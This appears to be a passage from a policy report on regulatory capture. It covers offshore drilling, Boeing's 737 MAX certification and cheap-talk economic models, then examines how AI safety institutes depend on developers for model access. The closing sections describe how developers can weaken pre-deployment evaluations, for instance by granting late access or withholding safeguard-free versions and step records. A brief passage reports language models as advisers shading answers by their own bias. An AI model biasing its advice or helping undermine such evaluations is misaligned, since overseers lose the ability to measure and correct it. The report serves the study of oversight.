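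The more notorious evidence concerns gifts. Reiss recounts that investigators examined the programme through which the agency took some of its royalties in oil rather than cash. They found staff accepting meals, drinks and lodging from oil companies, and abusing alcohol and drugs at parties organised by the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general called it a culture of ethical failure. But the programme sold oil and did not approve wells, so the parties do not explain the missing test. After moving revenue collection to another office, the government split the rest of the agency in 2011, separating leasing from the enforcement of safety rules.

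### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint private individuals to do some of its certification work, because it could not employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under an arrangement in force since 2009, Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. They examined parts of Boeing's designs, and for many purposes their approval counted as the FAA's.

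Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings led MCAS to force down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.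 The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS, because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing system and had not properly explained how much more powerful it later became.

Only some of this is evidence of capture. The managers' treatment of their specialists may be, since Boeing pressed for the decisions and the FAA gave way. Withholding information is deception, which could also mislead a fully independent regulator. But delegation made the deception easier, because an FAA engineer who had run the simulator tests would have seen the pilot's reaction without relying on Boeing to report it.

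Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in a law of December 2020. The law gave the FAA the power to approve each employee Boeing chooses for this work, and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with it. It also barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the FAA itself has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, experts appointed under the law reported that some of Boeing's authorised employees still feared retaliation.

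The FAA had meanwhile stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed the company's general authority for three years, and in late September it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA can therefore regularly compare a sample of aircraft its inspectors have checked with those Boeing has passed.

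### When closeness is harmless or useful

A close relationship between a regulator and an industry is a reason to look for capture, but it proves little by itself. In April 2011 a Southwest Airlines aircraft lost a section of its outer skin in flight and made an emergency landing. The FAA had been far too friendly with the airline a few years earlier, so a return to old habits seemed an obvious explanation. According to Reiss, investigators found that the airline had carried out all the required inspections. The FAA, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part could not fail. The FAA immediately ordered detailed inspections of the affected models after 30,000 flights and every 500 flights after that.

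Critics sometimes blame capture for favouritism that a legislature asked for. Baxter notes that Congress founded the Comptroller's office in 1863 mainly to build up a system of national banks, and that the office still promotes those banks as part of its implicit mandate. One can criticise that mandate without assuming that anyone has corrupted the office.

Reiss argues that calling a relationship "capture" prejudges whether it is harmful. She sees no clear line between capture and collaboration, which may differ only in degree or in their results, and she would compare a close relationship with the realistic alternatives rather than with an ideal regulator. Her examples from aviation suggest some conditions under which closeness helps. The FAA kept its power to order repairs while it collected the airlines' voluntary reports, and one researcher linked those reports to orders the agency later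 issued. The airlines also had a strong interest in avoiding crashes. The public did not benefit from the FAA's close relationship with Southwest, where the agency had failed to act on what it knew.

Baxter's conditions require a regulator to have enough money and expertise to judge what firms tell it, and to rotate its staff so that they don't grow too attached to one company. They also require that outsiders can see what passes between the regulator and the firms and have a real chance to respond. These conditions are demanding. As Pagliari observes in *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012), the contact that keeps financial regulators up to date on fast-changing markets also exposes them to undue influence, and a regulator with few experts of its own is least able to judge what it hears.

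### Advice and decisions

Capture can begin with advice alone. In the foreword to Pagliari's book, Robert Jenkins, who led the British investment industry's trade association in 2008, recalls bankers going to Downing Street to advise ministers on a crisis that bankers had largely caused. He says almost nobody was there to offer another view. Ministers still made the decisions, so advisers with other views could have changed them. The regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite would go further and give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to sue offenders.

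Hearing from more people would have helped much less at Boeing, where the company's own employees approved parts of the design and an outside critic might not have known there was anything to question. Offshore drilling is an intermediate case. The government kept its legal power to decide, but it had so few specialists that it often adopted the industry's text as its own. An agency in that position can hand a decision to the industry even if no law delegates it.

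Neither disaster is direct evidence about an industry veto, which would let firms block a rule rather than approve their own work. But in offshore drilling, the petroleum institute helped delay a compulsory safety system for nearly two decades with only lobbying, comments and a voluntary alternative. A veto would have let it block the system without offering an alternative.

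## What a regulator can learn from an interested party

Officials usually need an industry's advice, so they must judge how far to trust it. Suppose the owners of the battery plants know how many inspections a year their cells need, and the regulator does not. The owners also want slightly fewer inspections than the public interest requires. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser in this position can credibly tell a listener who knows about the bias but cannot check the facts. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the speaker faces no penalty for a false statement.

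### Why biased advice is vague

Suppose the right number of inspections is anywhere from 0 to 20 a year, all equally likely as far as the regulator knows, and the owners always want one fewer than that. The regulator might try to correct for this by adding one to the number they give. But owners who expect the correction will understate by two, and if the regulator then adds two, they will understate by three. The regulator therefore can't trust an exact number or reliably correct it.

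A rough statement can still be honest. Suppose the owners say only that the plants need inspecting "rarely" or "often", and the regulator responds with 6 inspections or 16. Owners who know that the right number is 15 would like 14. They still say "often", which is true, because 6 and 16 are so far apart that lying would get them far fewer inspections than they want, and their own plants might burn down.

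Owners switch from "rarely" to "often" when the right number reaches 12, because they would then like 11, which is halfway between the regulator's 6 and 16. "Rarely" therefore means anything from 0 to 12 and "often" anything from 12 to 20, and 6 and 16 are the midpoints of those ranges. "Rarely" covers the wider range because owners are tempted to say it. The regulator learns more when they say "often", against their own interest, because that range is narrower.

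### The model in symbols

Let x be the right strictness of a rule, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The industry knows x and the regulator does not. If the regulator sets the strictness at a, its loss is (a − x)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The industry's loss is (a − x + b)², which is smallest when a = x − b. The number b is the industry's bias. In the inspection example it is one in 20, or 0.05. (Crawford and Sobel's adviser wants a higher number rather than a lower one, but the arithmetic is the same.)

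When the industry names a category, the regulator sets the rule at its midpoint. An industry whose x falls exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between their midpoints, or it would want to move the boundary. Each category must therefore be 4b longer than the next stricter one. If the strictest has length L, then N categories have lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. These must add up to 1, so NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this is the maximum number of categories the industry can convey.

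With N categories, the regulator's average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term would be the loss if all the categories were the same length, and the second is the extra loss because their lengths differ.

At b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so N = 3. The categories run from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 1, and the average loss is 0.016. At b = 0.2 there are only two categories. One runs from 0 to 0.9, so the industry can credibly say little more than whether the rule should be extremely strict, and the average loss rises to 0.061. At b = 0.3 the expression is 1.2 even for two categories, so the industry can convey nothing. The regulator sets the rule at 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average, the same as it would without advice. The industry's advice is worthless whenever b is 0.25 or more.

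These figures assume that the two sides use as many categories as they can. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the field, notes that whenever n categories are possible, fewer are possible too. If the regulator expects the industry's statements to be uninformative, the industry has no reason to make them informative. A new regulator and its industry have no established understanding of what each statement means, so they may do worse than the formula predicts. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof of the general theorem but confirms the result.

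### Letting the industry decide

The regulator could also hand over the decision. The industry would set the rule at x − b, and the regulator would lose exactly b² every time. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this kind of deference with listening, and concluded that deference is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the listener's uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, a paper that Britain's financial regulator helped to fund, works out the comparison for the model used here. The table gives the regulator's average loss, so lower is better:

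| Bias | Ignore the industry | Listen | Defer | Defer above a legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Deference works better than listening for every bias up to about 0.29, including very small ones. It uses everything the industry knows but introduces a small, constant error, while listening loses most of the detail. For a small bias b, the loss from listening is about b/3, so halving the bias halves that loss but cuts the loss from deference to a quarter. Beyond 0.29, deference is worse than ignoring the industry.

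In the last column, the regulator sets a legal minimum at b and lets the industry choose any rule at least that strict. This reduces the loss to b² − 4b³/3 for biases up to 0.5. At b = 0.3, adding the minimum makes deference the best option instead of the worst. Ottaviani credits the idea to the economist Bengt Holmström.

This is the strongest argument in the report so far for giving an industry real power over rules, but it depends on some demanding assumptions, including that the regulator knows the industry's bias, b. If the regulator defers believing the bias is 0.1, it expects to lose 0.01, but it loses 0.09 if the bias is actually 0.3. The industry has a strong incentive to understate its bias.

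The regulator must also keep its promise to defer. Once the industry has chosen 0.6, a regulator that knows b is 0.05 can work out that the right answer is 0.65 and will want to change the rule. An industry that expects this will stop choosing honestly. Dessein found that keeping the power to veto the adviser's choice usually leaves the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Legislatures may well refuse to make such a promise on the public's behalf, and few ministers would keep it after an accident.

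The result also depends on the kind of decision. Strictness can take any value between 0 and 1, but many regulators have to say yes or no, for example to a licence. *Accept or Reject* finds that when a decision maker with no information of its own can only approve or reject a project, useful advice and deference lead to the same outcome, so deference has no advantage. In that case, a more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

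The argument also doesn't carry over to an industry veto, which lets firms block a rule but not replace it with a better one. Suppose the regulator proposes a single rule without consulting anyone, and strictness stays at zero if the industry blocks it. The industry will block the rule whenever the strictness it wants is closer to zero than to the proposal. For the three biases in the table, the regulator's best proposals are about 0.66, 0.63 and 0.58, with average losses of 0.039, 0.063 and 0.093. Each loss is larger than the loss from listening to an industry without a veto, though only barely at b = 0.2, and at b = 0.3 the regulator would do better with no contact. Talks before the proposal might reduce these losses. But a veto does not provide the benefit of deference, because the industry's knowledge never gets into the text of the rule.

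### When the regulator runs its own test

A regulator that can measure x for itself has a third option besides listening and deferring. Suppose its test is as likely to read too high as too low, and the squares of the test's errors average v (their variance). If the regulator sets the rule at the test's reading, its average loss is v. Using the test therefore beats deferring when v is below b², which means the test's typical error (the square root of v) is smaller than the industry's bias. This condition is slightly too strict, because the regulator could improve on the raw reading by combining it with what it already knows about x.

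At b = 0.05, a test with a typical error of 0.1 gives the regulator a loss of 0.01. That is less than the loss of 0.016 from listening to the industry, but four times the loss from deferring to it. At b = 0.2, the same test gives a much smaller loss than either. The regulator therefore gains most from spending money on a laboratory when the industry's interests differ most from the public's.

A rough test can do harm even when a regulator uses it alongside the industry's advice rather than in place of it. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the truth is 0, ½ or 1, and an expert wants the decision to be a third higher than it should be. Without a test, the expert honestly reveals when the truth is 0, and the decision maker's average loss is 0.042. If the decision maker has a test that is right 70 per cent of the time, the expert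 has less to fear from exaggerating, because the test will pull the decision back towards the truth. The expert therefore stops revealing anything, and the average loss rises to 0.071.

The decision maker would be better off promising not to run the test, but nobody would believe the promise, since looking at the result always helps once the expert has spoken. The expert also stops sharing information when the test is very accurate, but then the decision maker no longer needs the expert. The danger is a test accurate enough to change what the industry says but not accurate enough to replace its advice. Moreno de Barreda also describes earlier work by Olszewski in which the decision maker's own information has the opposite effect. If the expert cares about seeming honest, the decision maker can use that information to check the expert's statements, which encourages the truth.

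### Claims the regulator can check

Cheap talk is vague because the industry can say anything. The outcome is very different if the industry can prove what it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that they assumed speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose each owner has a certified report of how many inspections its plant needs, from 0 to 20, and can either disclose it or stay silent. The regulator starts by giving silent owners 10 inspections, the average. Every owner whose plant needs fewer than 10 then discloses. The remaining plants need between 10 and 20, so the regulator raises the number for silent owners to 15, and those whose plants need fewer than 15 disclose. The number rises to 17.5 and keeps moving towards 20, until only the owners whose plants need the most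 inspections have nothing to gain by disclosing. The regulator learns what every plant needs without forcing anyone to disclose, because it treats silence as a sign that a plant needs more inspections.

A regulator can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if it knows the information exists. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 2012 simulator session in which a pilot responded too slowly, and the FAA could not infer anything from the silence because it did not know there was anything to disclose. A company that has no report also looks the same as one that is hiding a bad report. And a company that runs ten tests can hand over only the best result, which would be true but misleading. A regulator can reduce these problems by requiring companies to register tests before running them and to report every result.

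The regulator must also be able to act when the owners stay silent. If a court would strike down any rule for which the regulator lacked positive evidence, the owners could safely say nothing. Medicines regulators avoid this problem because the law puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot sell a drug until it has shown that the drug works. This is also a reason to make the battery engineers hand over their evidence before they can suspend a rule, since a refusal would then count against them.

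### Advisers with opposed interests

Often nobody can prove the right answer, and the regulator has to rely on judgement. It may then help to hear from people with opposing biases. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two informed experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposing biases, a single round does not reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

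Hearing from opposing sides helps a regulator because each side is informative where the other is vague. The industry is most precise when it admits that a strict rule is necessary, while residents who want more inspections than they need would be most precise when they admit that a lax rule is enough. However, each side would also change what it said because the other was present.

If every member of an industry panel wants weaker rules, Krishna and Morgan's result implies that the regulator can do no better than to listen to the least biased member alone. For example, if a plant's engineers have a bias of 0.05 and its owners a bias of 0.2, the regulator should listen to the engineers and gains nothing by adding the owners, however many there are. But if the owners can fire the engineers, the engineers may in practice have the owners' bias.

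An opponent is useful only if it knows the facts, and residents usually don't. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes a reform that would partly correct this. A public-interest group would get the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue. The information could make the group an informed adviser instead of merely a suspicious one, the seat would let it answer the industry, and the right to sue would matter if the regulator and the industry agreed to ignore it. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the industry might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. A group could also be so extreme that the regulator would learn nothing from its claims, just as it learns nothing from an industry's claims when b is 0.3.

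Britain had a similar three-sided body, the Health and Safety Commission, from 1974 to 2008. It proposed rules for safety at work, and the Health and Safety Executive enforced them. The minister appointed a chairman and six to nine other members, three after consulting employers' organisations and three after consulting employees' organisations. The rest could come from local government, the professions and elsewhere. Neither employers nor unions had a majority. Trade unions could also appoint safety representatives, who from 1978 had legal rights to inspect workplaces and see certain documents, so the workers' side had its own source of information.

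The commission met Krishna and Morgan's conditions fairly well when the question was how much an employer should spend to protect its workers, but less well when employers and unions had the same interest. Both may want to keep a dangerous plant open, for example, and neither necessarily speaks for the people who live next to it. Deaths at work fell a great deal while the commission existed, but employment in mining and heavy industry did too, so the fall in deaths is weak evidence that three-sided rulemaking worked.

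Opposing biases can also help without a debate. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports, which can make it safer for the junior to tell the truth. For some degrees of conflict, the minister then does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it, the reverse of Dessein's result.

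### Repeated dealings, reputation and partial knowledge

In Crawford and Sobel's model the two sides meet once, but a regulator and its industry may deal with each other for decades. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that compromise can keep reports truthful when both parties are patient and expect to keep meeting. The adviser tells the whole truth, and the decision maker moves the decision towards what the adviser wants, but never more than halfway. At b = 0.2 the regulator's loss would then be at most 0.01, compared with 0.061 for listening once and 0.04 for deferring. If the regulator took the information and conceded nothing, the industry would stop supplying it.

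The public would be better off with a regulator that made concessions in return for information than with one that conceded nothing and learned little. An outsider who looked only at the decisions might still reasonably suspect capture, because every one would lean towards the industry. The arrangement also depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other for a long time, which may not be the case with a new regulator. The industry might expect the next government to abolish it, or the technology might change so fast that today's information is useless in two years.

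The regulator in the basic model is also never fooled. In Ottaviani's model, some listeners take advice literally, and the adviser cannot tell which. The adviser then exaggerates by b/(1 − p), where p is the share who are sceptical. If half of a country's local regulators are trusting and b is 0.05, the industry understates the necessary strictness by 0.1. It doesn't understate it further because the trusting regulators already set laxer rules than the industry wants, and loosening those rules more would hurt the industry more than it would gain from the sceptical regulators. The sceptical regulators reliably correct for the understatement and learn the exact truth, so they can benefit from the credulity of the trusting ones, who each lose 0.01.

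People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in laboratory versions of the game, people reveal less as their interests diverge, but often more than they would in the model's most informative outcome. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the same when they gave the adviser's role to eight AI language models, which mostly announced the true value plus their own bias. A trade association with lawyers and a long-term strategy may behave more as the theory predicts than the laboratory subjects or the language models did.

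The model assumes that the industry gets its knowledge for free, but real companies must pay for tests and will do so only if the results might help them. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argues that a government can therefore benefit from a regulator the industry can sway, provided the industry has to produce useful information to do it. The government should choose officials who start out more opposed to the industry than the government is, so that persuasion brings them closer to its position. This argument supports only openness to evidence, not influence through jobs or dinners.

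Finally, neither side usually knows everything. If the industry's own estimate of x has errors with variance w, the expected loss from deference rises to b² + w, and the regulator's own test is more accurate than deferring whenever v is below b² + w. With a new technology w may be large, as it was for the physicists who could judge the existing design for a hydrogen bomb but did not foresee the one that worked. The regulator may also know things that a company does not, such as how often similar equipment has failed elsewhere. Moreno de Barreda cites work by Watson in which two parties hold complementary information, and the expert prefers to tell the truth because it does not know which decision is best without the other's information. A battery company that has never had a fire could be in that position if the regulator has investigated twenty battery fires.

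## What AI safety institutes depend on developers for

An AI safety institute that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer for access, because the developer holds the only copies. Neither British nor American law requires the developer to agree. A regulator of battery plants, by contrast, could buy a cell and overheat it in its own laboratory. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the results with the public, as the Associated Press noted in a November 2026 report carried by ABC News.

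Developers therefore have a strong check on the institutes, although no legislature gave it to them. A developer can stop an evaluation by withholding its model and does not have to explain why, whereas a bank that wanted to delay a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule had to persuade a judge.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and gives the institute's staff access to it, for example through a connection to the developer's servers. The staff give the model tasks relevant to national security, such as finding a flaw in software and using it to break in. They compare the number of tasks it completes with the results for earlier models and report their findings to the company. The company can then fix any problems, postpone the release or go ahead anyway.

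To find out what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards as well as the one the public will use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. If a model with these safeguards completes none of 50 attacks, testers cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or declined to try. If a version without them then completes 20, testers know that only the safeguards keep users from those 20 attacks, and they can test separately how easily somebody could get around the safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, only the developer can make such a version.

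Testers also need to see how a model reached its answer, particularly when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations and is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that if an agent were asked to book a flight, older methods would check only whether it had booked the right one. Unless testers look at every step, he said, they can miss an enormous mistake along the way. No standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, so an institute has to negotiate with each company over what its testers will see.

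In return, the company gets free testing by experts whose knowledge it may be unable to buy. Evaluators from across the American government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST's agreements allow testing in classified settings. A private testing firm may not have staff with the necessary security clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer made this point in November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, although he was promoting his own bill for compulsory government reviews.

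The institute has no say in whether the model comes out. NIST describes the improvements that companies make after its tests as voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts it more bluntly: nobody at the developers or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. (Transformer is a news site about AI, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research.)

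### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST later announced a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If a company had broken its word and stopped supplying models, the institute could not have taken it to court.

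Both agreements survived the change of administration in 2025, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five. Politicians can therefore change what the institute asks developers for, but each developer decides whether to provide it.

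NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If all of them took place after the first agreements, that is about two a month, a lot for a small office. But the figure includes work on models already in public use. It also doesn't show which version the testers used, whether a company changed anything afterwards, or how long the testers had, and the government would learn more from four month-long evaluations than from forty that each took an afternoon.

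Before the end of May, the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. NIST had already sent out the announcement in its email bulletin, so the removal hid little. Still, a public list of agreements is useful. If outsiders know that most developers let the institute test their models, they can draw conclusions about one that does not. Without a list, they can't tell whether a developer refused testing or was evaluated without an announcement.

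### Weakening a test without refusing it

A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny rarely needs to refuse testing outright. It can grant access a few days before release, supply only the version with safeguards, or withhold the record of the model's steps. Each of these makes the test less accurate, and the developer can still truthfully announce that a government institute evaluated its model.

Crawford and Sobel's model can illustrate how much poor access matters. Suppose someone uses the institute's result to set a safety requirement, and the developer's bias is 0.2. At that bias, relying on an accurate test is much better than deferring to the industry. But if poor access raises the test's typical error to 0.25, taking the result at face value leads to an average loss of about 0.063, compared with 0.04 from letting the developer choose. An institute that knew how poor its test was could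 discount the result and lose less, but it may not know what the developer left out. The case for a public laboratory rested on its ability to measure something for itself, and here the industry controls some of the access it needs to do that.

The risk of losing access could also affect what an institute writes. Its staff will want to test the company's future models, so they have a reason to soften criticism or send it privately. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether either institute has done this, because a mild report may mean that the model was fairly safe.

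### What a refusal might cost

The law does not require developers to give government testers access to their models, but a developer cannot be sure that refusing would have no consequences. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Neither decision seems to have been punishment for avoiding tests, and CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. But a company that has seen the government block a competitor's product may be more reluctant to refuse the government's testers.

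The formal rules are less strict than this. According to MeriTalk, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for early access and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing. On their account, a large American developer can refuse the institute's requests, but refusing the White House is risky.

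Developers may also want the institute to do well. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to AP. A company could ask for this because it values the testing, because it would rather deal with a well-funded tester than with a regulator that can fine it, or both.

### Money, staff and influence in Britain and the United States

Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding of CAISI, the American centre, while AP reported in November that CAISI's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, while AP counted only the money from Congress. Both comparisons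 suggest a British budget between $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million).

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money, 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff, July 2026 | Fewer than a third as many as the British | More than three times as many as the American |
| Publication, mid-2026 | Officials told it in June to pause public reports of its model reviews | Developers publish some of its findings in their own reports |
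| Influence, July 2026 | Marginal in decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Leadership | An acting director since July 2026 | An interim director appointed in September 2025 |

Most of the rows on staff, influence and leadership rest on Transformer's article. The article's best evidence that the British institute uses its resources well comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their own models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but companies choose what goes into their cards, and CAISI's findings may have been classified or acted on without credit. CAISI does not seem to lack ability, as Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest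 technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

The British institute gets its influence partly from people who also work close to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But its money and connections don't give it a right to see developers' models. Most leading developers are American, so a British minister would also have less power over them than an American president has.

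### A director removed and publication stopped

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The administration does not appear to have been applying a general rule about industry backgrounds, since Christiano had also come from a developer and was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. Someone worried about capture could nonetheless defend the removal, because a person who has just left a developer might go easy on it or hope to return.

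Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

CAISI stopped publishing reports of its model reviews in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. That order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to measure models' cyber capabilities in secret, and let the NSA's director decide when developers and researchers could see the results.

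Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June to ask for publication to resume. AP dates Congress's questions about the halt later, to August. Budd's office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

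The halt was not complete. In July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on NIST's website. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre has also kept producing general guidance. Under the centre's new name, NIST has announced a document on preparing for incidents in training and evaluation.

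What had apparently disappeared by August was anything about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports of this in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". He asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the agreements from the website and the departures of both directors. (His letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him.)

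It is reasonable to keep some results secret, since a report explaining how a model broke into a bank's network could help the next attacker. But a summary could leave out the method, and security is a much weaker reason for withholding what a Chinese chatbot says about the Chinese government. The order to pause may have been broader than the danger required, or officials may have wanted to settle which agency was in charge before any agency published.

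### Officials moved towards the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both men, and Lutnick had invited them to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official told The Information that the White House had planned the move because it had had trouble coordinating with the Department of Commerce and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where it made decisions about AI.

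In AP's more cautious account of 8 November, two former officials spoke only of informal reporting. Critics feared that findings about the industry would be softer and that politics would affect decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thought this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should explain and justify such decisions to the public.

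Earlier events give some support to the hope that the move would make the centre more prominent. When the administration decided what to do about Mythos and Fable, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technology, but Transformer found that his centre's own evaluations had little effect on the outcome. People who report to the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made. Britain's experience also suggests that closeness to a head of government can help an institute, since Transformer considers Leung's second job a source of influence rather than a problem.

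The British and American governments have treated their institutes differently. Leung can take the British institute's findings to the prime minister. In Washington, the White House removed one director, and administration officials stopped most public assessments. The British institute has no firm guarantee against the same treatment, because it is part of a government department and a minister could presumably order a similar halt.

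Later in November the administration replaced Cairncross, one of the centre's two new superiors, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. A person familiar with the decision said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had sometimes clashed with colleagues and the technology industry over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules. An informal reporting line depends heavily on who holds the senior job, and CAISSI's staff may have to explain their work again to someone with different views.

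The centre's purpose has become less clear. Speaking to AP, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing plays if the administration also encourages companies to test their own models or hire outside evaluators. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. AP notes that developers can limit what independent evaluators see, or decline to be evaluated by them at all. A developer that found a government institute too demanding could then point to an auditor it had chosen.

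### Dependence on developers and subordination to politicians

An institute can depend on developers for access to the models it tests and answer to politicians for what it publishes. Chinese models help to separate the two problems. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released model weights, the numbers a trained model runs on, so an institute can download the models and test them without the company's permission. Yet the reported gap in publication included these tests, so a law forcing American companies to hand over their models would not have made those results public.

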